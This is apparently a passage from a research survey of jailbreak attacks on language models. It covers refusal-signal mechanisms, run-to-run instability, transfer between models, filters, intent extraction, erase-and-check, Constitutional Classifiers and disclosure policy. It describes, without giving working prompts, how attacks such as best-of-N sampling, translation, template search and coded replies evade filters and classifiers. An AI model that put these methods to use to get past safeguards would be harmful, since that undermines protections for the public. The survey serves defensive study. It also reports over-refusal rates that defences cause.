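*JailbreakLens: Interpreting Jailbreak Mechanism in the Lens of Representation and Circuit* (2024), which is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' visual tool of the same name, tracks two signals in a model's activations throughout its reply, one associated with refusal and the other with agreement. The results suggest that jailbreaks work through more than one process. When a model received a harmful request directly, the refusal signal was strong early in the reply. It never appeared with the most deceptive jailbreak prompts. With less deceptive ones, it sometimes appeared at the start, and the model then either bypassed it immediately or kept replying as the signal gradually weakened.

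If the refusal signal never appears, the prompt has probably stopped the model from recognising the request as harmful. This could happen because safety training didn't cover the form of the request (mismatched generalisation), or because the prompt sets a scene that makes the request look harmless. If the signal appears and then fades, the model probably recognised the harm, but something else in the prompt outweighed it. This is the expected pattern when objectives compete, for example when a template has a rule about how the reply must begin.

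Different jailbreak prompts probably weaken refusal in different ways, but they may all affect a common later step in the model. The probes' poor performance on new attack styles fits this view, though it could also come from how the researchers trained them. A shared later step would explain why shifting activations in one way changed compliance with many different requests. Components could still contribute to that step in different ways.

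These studies compared whole attack styles, machine-generated suffixes or complete prompts, and none measured the components of a template separately. To test whether a character description and a rule against refusing work differently, researchers could run prompts with both components, either one alone, or neither, and record the harmfulness measure and the refusal signal for each version. If the description lowered the harmfulness measure, and the rule reduced refusals without changing that measure, the two components would work through different mechanisms. Patching activations from runs with the rule into runs without it would then show where in the model the rule has its effect.

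## Whether findings hold for other models, later versions and repeated runs

Most findings so far come from a few models, each tested over a short period. Before acting on a claim such as "the character description matters most", a developer needs to know whether it would hold in a second run of the test, on a different model or after an update to the same model. Broad patterns often hold across these changes, but rankings of individual templates are much less stable.

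### Running the same prompt again

Chat models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of the labels changed over five runs. Larsen attributes this to tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and to errors by the judge.

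On Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the overall verdict from many replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen therefore recommends collecting one reply per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Replies to jailbreak prompts may vary more, because in Larsen's data the requests that a model answered more often also had less stable labels. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten replies to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge gave the lowest possible score to at least one reply and the highest to another.

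This variation between runs largely averages out in a test with many queries, but it can lead to a wrong explanation of a single success. Suppose a prompt works 30% of the time and a researcher sees it work once. The researcher then deletes each of its six components separately and tries each shortened version once. Even if none of the components matters, about four of the six versions will fail, and those four components will look essential. Trying each version ten times would help, because a version that still worked 30% of the time would fail all ten tries only about 3% of the time.

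### Looking for a pattern in the successes

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that succeeds largely through repetition. It randomly changes a request, for example by scrambling letters or changing capitals, until a version works. The models they tested are now old, but their analysis of the successful versions is still a useful warning.

The researchers gave models lists of successful and failed text prompts and asked them to describe each list. The models identified no difference between the two. For spoken requests, the researchers found no significant link between what a request was about and changes to features such as speed, pitch and background noise.

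The successes were also hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts worked about 30% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover reliable patterns.

Luck cannot be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of the unchanged requests on the first try, so with a 46% success rate on repeated tries, some of the altered versions must have made a harmful answer more likely. The analysis didn't find a readable feature that explained why. Asking a model to describe the prompts is also a weak test, because a model may be unable to report what affects its own replies.

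A researcher who studied only the successful prompts could easily find a pattern that arose by chance. Suppose ten versions of a prompt succeed and the researcher checks them for 20 unrelated features, each present in half of all the versions tried. Even if none of the features affects success, there is a 35% chance that at least one will appear in nine or more of the successes, or in at most one. To test such a pattern, the researcher would have to write new prompts with and without the feature and compare their success rates, leaving out the attempts that suggested the pattern.

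The difficulty of a request was much more consistent across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for pairs that included a version of Llama 3 with the circuit-breaking defence. Two models can therefore appear to share weaknesses partly because some requests are easier to get answered on almost any model.

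### Models trained in the same way

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much vulnerability varies when developers repeat the same training. The researchers used 25 sets of pretraining data and pretrained three models separately on each set. They then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with one billion parameters each. The researchers collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

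The table compares pairs of models. A template's lead is how far its success rate exceeds another template's on the first model, and the lead reverses if the other template does better on the second model.

| Measure | Same pretraining run | Same data, separate runs | Different data and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between success rates on each prompt | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts with at least 90% success on one model that also reach 90% on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
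| Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Repeating the pretraining changed the results much more than repeating the safety training did. Changing the data as well made little further difference to which prompts worked, but it had a larger effect on how often jailbreaks succeeded overall. The most successful of 91 templates remained the most successful in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

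Models from separate runs still have much in common, with a high correlation of 0.811. Part of this similarity comes from some templates being generally strong and some requests being generally easy. When Chang and colleagues removed both effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap between the first two kinds of pair grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from separate runs are much more alike in which templates are generally strong than in which template works with which request.

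The judge missed many refusals, so it put the average success rate at 52.8%, compared with 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. Human labels for four of the models still showed a gap between pairs with the same pretraining run and pairs with separate runs, but the gap was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels. The researchers tested only small models, so the gap might be different in much larger ones.

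These results suggest that a new version built on the same pretrained model will probably keep most of the old version's weak points. This is less certain for real updates than for the models in this study, because developers usually change the safety-training examples as well as their order. Developers should repeat the tests if a new version comes from a new pretraining run.

### When a jailbreak works on another model

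Angell and colleagues studied how well a jailbreak prompt's success on one model predicts its success on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful queries and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They defined a prompt's strength on one model as the average score of that model's ten replies, and counted the prompt as successful on another model if the best of that model's ten replies scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

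To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model and drew a link to each of them. They then calculated

similarity = number of links found in both models / number of links found in either model

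If the two models' lists of 100 neighbours always had 50 prompts in common, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse harmful requests.

When two models were highly similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. When they were less similar, it predicted success well for some pairs and poorly for others. Defenders can therefore expect a jailbreak to transfer between highly similar models, but it may also transfer between less similar ones. The relationship between similarity and transfer was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but this result rests on only six models, or 15 pairs.

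These predictions also combine the effects of templates and queries. If both models readily answer some queries, prompts containing those queries will succeed on both, even if the models respond differently to the templates. Comparing templates separately for each query would remove this effect.

The researchers also deliberately made models more similar. They trained one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with examples of its own refusals. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the trained model then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the training also changed which prompts counted as strong. Training a second copy on a different model's answers would help show whether the similarity itself caused the increase.

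The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks using personas transfer to other models far more often than those using ciphers. This is plausible because a cipher works only if the model can read it, as Wei and colleagues' Base64 results showed. Findings about personas may therefore apply more widely than findings about encodings.

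Findings about a model's internals may transfer to other models less easily than text prompts do. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer to another model only when the two models arrange those representations in similar ways.

A prompt that works on two models may depend on different components in each. The six-component ablation showed such differences. Neither Angell and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues removed individual components. To learn which component matters on a new model, a developer still has to repeat the ablation on that model.

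### Predicting vulnerability from behaviour

Researchers can also compare models from their replies alone. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used replies from 82 models to 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful. With an embedding model, they measured how much two models' replies to the same prompts differed in meaning. They predicted a new model's jailbreak success rate from the known rates of models with similar replies. They could combine this prediction with the new model's own results on a small sample of prompts.

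They tested the predictions on 79 of the models, using one judge that looked for refusal phrases and another that used GPT-4o-mini. They also tested a defence that places an example attack and refusal before the user's prompt. For each new model, they compared the example that worked best on the most similar model with one that worked best on another model from the same provider.

| Result | Refusal-phrase judge | GPT-4o-mini judge |
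|---|---|---|
| Finding the most vulnerable quarter of models, using similar models | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Finding them from the new model's own results only | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Fall in attack success with the defence from the most similar model | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Fall with a defence from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

The first two rows use five prompts per model. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.25. Under both judges, results from similar models help when the new model has very few test results of its own. With 50 prompts, combining the two sources raised the score to 0.94 under the refusal-phrase judge, but the new model's own results alone were almost as accurate.

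The choice of judge mattered more for the defences. Choosing the most similar model instead of one from the same provider gained 4.1 points under the refusal-phrase judge but 0.9 under GPT-4o-mini. The defences also made models refuse more harmless requests. When Helm and colleagues gave models the examples that had worked best on them, the models answered 47% of harmless prompts, down from 68%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

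These predictions are about the overall jailbreak success rate for a model, so they can help a developer decide which models to test first but not which prompt components to test. The researchers also tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. The success rate ranged from 22% to 80% without any change to the model's weights. Anyone reporting a finding about a component therefore needs to record the system prompt as well as the model's name.

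### When developers train on a known template

Developers often add well-known jailbreak prompts to a model's safety training. The updated model may then refuse a template because its wording appeared in that training, even though the weakness the template exploited remains. This may have happened with the famous character names in the GPT-3.5 case study.

Suppose a template succeeds 60% of the time with a character description and 20% without it. The table gives invented success rates for two possible effects of an update.

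| Character description | Before the update | After, if the model learned the wording | After, if the weakness is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Same character, reworded | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| New character of the same type | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Before the update, removing the original character description lowers success by 40 points. Afterwards, removing it never lowers success, whether the model has only learned that wording or the weakness is gone. An ablation of the old template would therefore suggest in both cases that character descriptions no longer help an attacker. Testing a new character distinguishes the two cases, because it still adds 40 points in the first and adds nothing in the second.

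The surrounding text needs to be new too, because the model may react to another part of the template and refuse every version. People who haven't seen the training examples should write the new characters, and researchers should confirm that these characters worked before the update. Researchers should also test harmless role-play, since a model that now refuses all role-play would appear to have lost the weakness.

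Chang and colleagues removed some public jailbreak prompts from their test because those prompts also appeared in their models' safety-training data. Otherwise, a template might have looked weak only because the models had already trained on it.

Xue and colleagues' rewording test suggests that refusals depend partly on familiar wording. Kirch and colleagues' probes also did worse on unfamiliar attack styles, but a probe only predicts a model's behavior and does not defend the model.

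Research on correcting a model's activations gives more reason to expect that a defence can work against unfamiliar attacks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied four older open models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. According to an online summary, *jailbreak steering generalization*, they compared a model's activations for the same requests with and without a jailbreak, then used the average difference to correct its activations. A correction based on one group of jailbreaks also helped prevent jailbreaks from other groups. But this method changes activations directly, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to refuse one template would also refuse a new template of the same type.

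## What defenders can do with the findings

A developer who knows which parts of a jailbreak prompt matter can search incoming prompts for those parts, strip them out, or train the model to resist them. All three have trouble with attacks written in new words. The best-supported defence, a classifier that evaluates what the user is asking for and what the model is answering, depends much less on knowing the parts.

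### Filters that look for words

A keyword filter blocks or flags any prompt that contains a listed word or phrase. Defenders can draw the list from word and component studies, including, for example, phrases about ignoring rules or the names of well-known characters. The filter takes almost no computation to run, and Pan and colleagues write that deployed systems often rely on this kind of matching.

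Such a filter can catch many copied templates, as Hawkins and colleagues' word-score classifier did. But jailbreak prompts are rare in ordinary use, so most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. For example, a filter might catch 95% of jailbreak prompts and wrongly flag 1% of other prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, 100,000 prompts contain 100 attempts, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 harmless prompts, so 91% of its flags are wrong. Many of those harmless prompts would come from novelists, security staff and other people with ordinary reasons to use alarming words.

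Attackers can also avoid the listed words. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 jailbreak attacks, found a likely example. The most successful attack was LAA, which starts from a hand-written template and improves it by automated search. On Llama 3.1, LAA succeeded on 55% of questions, while translating the question into Zulu succeeded on 21%. On questions about terrorism, however, LAA never succeeded, and the translation worked 40% of the time. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards for this subject react to particular English phrases, because an LAA prompt always contains the original question and a Zulu prompt does not. This explanation is a guess based on ten questions, but it fits the earlier finding that replacing a single trigger word can reduce refusals.

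### Recovering the plain request

Defenders can also remove the template and judge the underlying request. Pan and colleagues built the Guardrail Advisor for this, using their causal graph of prompt features. When their classifier flags a prompt, the Advisor receives the prompt and the graph and writes a plain statement of what the user wants. Other safety mechanisms can then judge that statement instead of the disguised original. To make the Advisor, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on complicated prompts paired with hand-written statements of intent.

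To test whether the graph helped, they trained a second extractor on the same examples without it. They used BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of word overlap, to compare each extractor's output with the hand-written statements. On both measures, 100 means a perfect match.

| Measure | What it compares | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 7.65 | 11.34 |
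| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 23.32 | 29.36 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 6.53 | 9.80 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence in common | 19.86 | 25.86 |

The graph improved every score, but word overlap does not measure blocked attacks. If the harmless query were "How do I tie a bowline?", an extractor that returned "How do I untie a bowline?" would match five of the six words and get a ROUGE-1 score of 83, although the meaning is the opposite. An extractor that returned "The user wants instructions for a loop knot" would capture the request fairly well but match only the word "a", for a score of 14. The second extractor would be more useful because a safety mechanism needs the meaning. Even a perfect extraction blocks nothing unless the next mechanism recognises the request as harmful.

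Pan and colleagues measured attack success in a simulated contest, using their own rewriting tool to strengthen the attacks. With the Advisor in place, strengthened attacks succeeded 5.00% of the time on the researchers' data and 0.13% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.0% and 12.8% for Qwen without the Advisor. This is much better evidence than the overlap scores, but it doesn't show that the causal analysis contributed anything, because the contest compared the Advisor with no defence, not with the extractor that lacked the graph.

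Qwen gave harmful answers to 6.67% of the StrongREJECT queries before any rewriting, so the result with the Advisor is also lower than one would expect if the Advisor merely restored the plain query. In the paper's example, the Advisor describes the user's intention instead of repeating the question. A model may refuse a description that begins "The intent is to" more often than an ordinary question. If so, it might also refuse more harmless requests. Pan and colleagues say the Advisor should reduce wrongful refusals, but they report no refusal rate for harmless prompts.

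A developer would also have to decide whether the model answers the original prompt or only the extracted request. If someone asks for a bedtime story narrated by a ferry captain, passing on only the bare request would lose the narrator. The system could instead screen the extracted request and then answer the original prompt, but any mistake in the extraction would then let the full jailbreak prompt through.

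### Deleting or scrambling the input

Erase-and-check, a 2023 defence by Kumar and colleagues, works like an automated ablation. To defend against a suffix, it deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, without analysing what they mean. It sends every shortened version to a safety filter and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens and the system deletes up to 20, one of the shortened versions must be the original query. The system is therefore guaranteed to reject the prompt if the filter flags the original query as harmful. The guarantee doesn't cover longer additions or rewritten queries, and it requires many more filter runs when the added text could be anywhere. Checking for a suffix takes 21 runs, while checking every possible block of up to 20 tokens in a 500-token prompt takes about 9,800.

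SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's replies. This helps against machine-generated suffixes, which often fail when a few characters change. A role-play template usually still makes sense with some typing errors, so the defence works less well against it.

Chu and colleagues later tested eight defences, including erase-and-check but not SmoothLLM. The table gives average success rates for seven of their attacks, across five models for GCG and nine for the others. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that screens inputs.

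| Attack | How it changes the question | No added defence | Erase-and-check | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Adds a template improved by search | 87% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM | Adds a well-known role-play template | 62% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Adds a machine-generated suffix | 57% | 46% | 12% | 2% |
| Zulu | Translates it | 30% | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| PAIR | Has a model rewrite it repeatedly | 64% | 33% | 56% | 16% |
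| TAP | Has a model try several lines of rewriting | 65% | 35% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Substitutes harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 58% | 57% | 36% |

Erase-and-check did little against GCG, the kind of attack it was designed to stop, but nearly eliminated the success of AIM and LAA. These two attacks use long templates, so deleting a short stretch would rarely expose the plain question. The safety filter probably recognised the templates themselves, in which case the drop in success was due more to the filter than to the deletion.

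### When the most successful attack is easy to stop

LAA was the most successful attack on undefended models, but Prompt-Guard alone reduced its success rate to zero. DrAttack started 24 points lower and still worked 36% of the time against all eight defences together. For a system with an input filter,

success against the system = share of prompts that pass the filter × success rate of those prompts

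A template that always works on the model is no threat to the system if the filter blocks it every time. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from a fixed set of templates yield similar prompts, which a classifier can learn to recognise. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack produce more varied and natural text.

A long character description might contribute more to a jailbreak prompt's success than any other component and also be the easiest for a filter to detect. An ablation on the model without filters would rank it first, but removing it might help the attacker against a system with filters. To find which component poses the greatest remaining risk, developers therefore need to repeat the ablation with their filters switched on.

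Model updates can also change the ranking. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months. After OpenAI switched to a new version in February 2024, the well-known templates and most forms of encoding largely stopped working, while PAIR and TAP remained fairly stable.

The zeros in the table apply to the templates that Chu and colleagues tested. No one rewrote those templates to get past Prompt-Guard, as a determined attacker would. The comparison also left one successful method out of the defence tests. This method sends the plain question 50 times with different generation settings, such as temperature, and succeeds if any answer is harmful. It worked on 68% of questions, more than every attack in the table except LAA, and its prompts contain no jailbreak text for a filter to detect.

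Some of the remaining successes may also matter less than they seem, because the models answered 42% of the questions without any jailbreak. That rate ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for a category about hiding the use of AI. Chu and colleagues do not break down the results with all eight defences by subject, so DrAttack's 36% could come largely from questions that models answer anyway.

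They also don't report how many harmless prompts the eight defences blocked. False alarms add up when a system rejects every prompt that any of its defences flags. If each of the eight wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, together they would block about 15%.

### Training on a model's weak points

Some of the security experts who tried the JailbreakLens tool suggested finding the prompt components to which a model is most vulnerable and building a small set of safety training examples around them. Developers usually train on large collections of jailbreak prompts, which can make a model refuse too much. In principle, the smaller set would fix the main weaknesses and do less damage to the model's usefulness.

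No published study appears to have tested this proposal directly. In the closest one, *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) selected whole prompts by how often they worked on the model. They sampled 64 replies to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and had three judge models vote on whether each reply was harmful. They kept the prompts that produced at least one harmful reply and at least one safe reply, because training used a safe reply from the same model as the example to follow. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama 3 8B and 2,488 for Llama 3.2 3B.

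The researchers trained each model on the half of its prompts that had worked most often, or on a random half for comparison. In other versions, they alternated these prompts with harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks, such as long role-play requests. The table gives results on new prompts from the same collection.

| Training | Attack success, 8B | Refusal of harmless lookalikes, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Refusal of harmless lookalikes, 3B |
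|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half plus harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half plus harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on jailbreak prompts alone stopped most attacks, but the models then refused most harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. On a separate set of plain harmless prompts, training on the hardest half of the jailbreak prompts raised refusals from 4.5% to 32.0% for the 8B model and from 5.1% to 55.1% for the 3B model. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data eliminated some of these refusals, but a few more attacks succeeded.

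The benefit of choosing the hardest prompts is less clear. Without the lookalikes, it made almost no difference. With them, it lowered attack success by about 3 points but raised refusals of harmless lookalikes by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B model. The targeted training may simply have made the models more cautious, and adding fewer harmless examples to the random half could have done the same. To show that selection itself helps, the researchers would have to compare versions that refuse harmless prompts at the same rate.

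Further training of any kind may also explain part of the smaller model's improvement. When Gupta and colleagues trained that model only on ordinary harmless prompts, attack success fell from 20.1% to 11.8%. The same three judges chose the training prompts and scored the tests, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy those judges.

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) targets parts of the model instead. The tool identifies individual units in the network that help a model refuse or comply, and excludes those that also matter for general ability. Experts can then retrain the remaining units, using 100 examples of each of five attack types. Retraining only these units could limit side effects, but the researchers didn't test whether examples chosen by prompt component work better than others.

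A direct test would start with an ablation to find which component matters most for a given model. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on templates containing that component and another on the same number of random templates, with matching harmless examples for both. They would need to test both copies on newly written templates to check that neither had merely learned the wording of its training templates.

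### Classifiers that judge the request and the reply

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained to recognise dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a set of rules (the "constitution") for what the system should allow and block, then use language models to generate training examples from them. Sharma and colleagues presented the first practical version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

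A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around that design. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model reply in coded language that seemed harmless when the output classifier checked it without the prompt. Both methods tended to make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The size of the loss varied, so attackers might find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

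Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. This made disguises easier to detect but used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers. To reduce the compute, Anthropic had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The first stage can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal.

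In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model that is writing the reply. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. For training, the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens, which stops one alarming word from triggering a flag. The training labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful, not where the harm begins, so the researchers weight the training error at each token t by

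weight at t = exp(average score at t) / sum of exp(average score) over all tokens

This puts most of the weight on the passage that looks most harmful. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless, even if the exchange later becomes dangerous. When it flags an exchange, a second classifier reads the text and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

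The table compares the four designs. Each "serious jailbreak" got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
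| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final version uses about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

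A refusal rate of 0.05% means one refusal in every 2,000 requests, but those refusals may not be spread evenly across users. If one request in 200 were a legitimate question about biology or chemistry, and all the refusals were of those questions, the system would refuse 10% of them. The researchers found that a probe used alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

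The evidence that each design is harder to break than the one before is weaker than it looks in the table. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The designs were also protecting different Claude models when they were tested, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version without finding a prompt that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. The two-stage version without a probe also passed this test, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and considerable effort.

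According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the topic, for example whether the content concerns biology. Role-play wrapped around a biology question does not change the topic, so the template should affect this kind of filter less than one that looks for signs of a jailbreak. The filter still has to recognise the topic when an attacker disguises it.

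Component analysis is still useful alongside these classifiers. The classifiers cover only the subjects in their rules, and an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training. Component studies can show which kinds of disguise are missing from the classifier's training examples, and defenders can then use composite test suites to check whether new examples have closed the gap.

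### Publishing findings that also help attackers

Knowing which components make a jailbreak prompt work helps developers decide what to fix, but it also helps attackers decide what to include. Pan and colleagues used the same causal graph to build both the Guardrail Advisor and the tool that strengthens attacks, and they released their code. The experts who tried JailbreakLens also pointed out that pairs of weaker and stronger prompts could be used to train a model to write better jailbreaks.

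Even general findings may help attackers. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's combinations of techniques worked far more often than random ones, although most of the techniques were already public. Much of the expert's advantage therefore came from knowing which techniques to choose and combine, which is what researchers try to learn from component studies.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because other researchers can't check a redacted ablation and developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Chu and colleagues chose to publish. They argued that the benefits to society outweigh a small increase in risk, and said they would also inform the companies whose models they had tested. The MLCommons team and the researcher who ran the six-component ablation withheld their prompts.

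Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have no good way to report a jailbreak privately. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

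Their August 2026 article asks developers for four immediate changes:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish the criteria they use to judge how serious a jailbreak is, ideally with an independent appeal.
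- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited time while the companies worked on a fix, then publish them and receive credit and a reward. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on companies choosing to take part.

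The case for openness is that companies otherwise assess their own failures, which they have reasons to play down. Published figures on how many jailbreaks people report and how long fixes take would let governments and users compare developers. Researchers who distrust the official channels may also publish a working prompt on social media, which is worse than a delayed and limited disclosure. Gleave has a professional interest in more outside testing because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but anyone can check the terms of the companies' programmes.

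Google objects that jailbreaks do not suit this kind of programme because they need long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because blocking a known class of prompts is easier than removing the weakness behind it.

A software company can often show that a patch has closed a particular hole, but a model's refusal of the reported template doesn't show that the weakness is gone. If the findings are published as soon as the original prompt fails, a general description of the component could lead attackers to a version that still works. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by testing newly written versions before it treats the problem as fixed. It could also set a firm deadline so that a company can't delay publication indefinitely.
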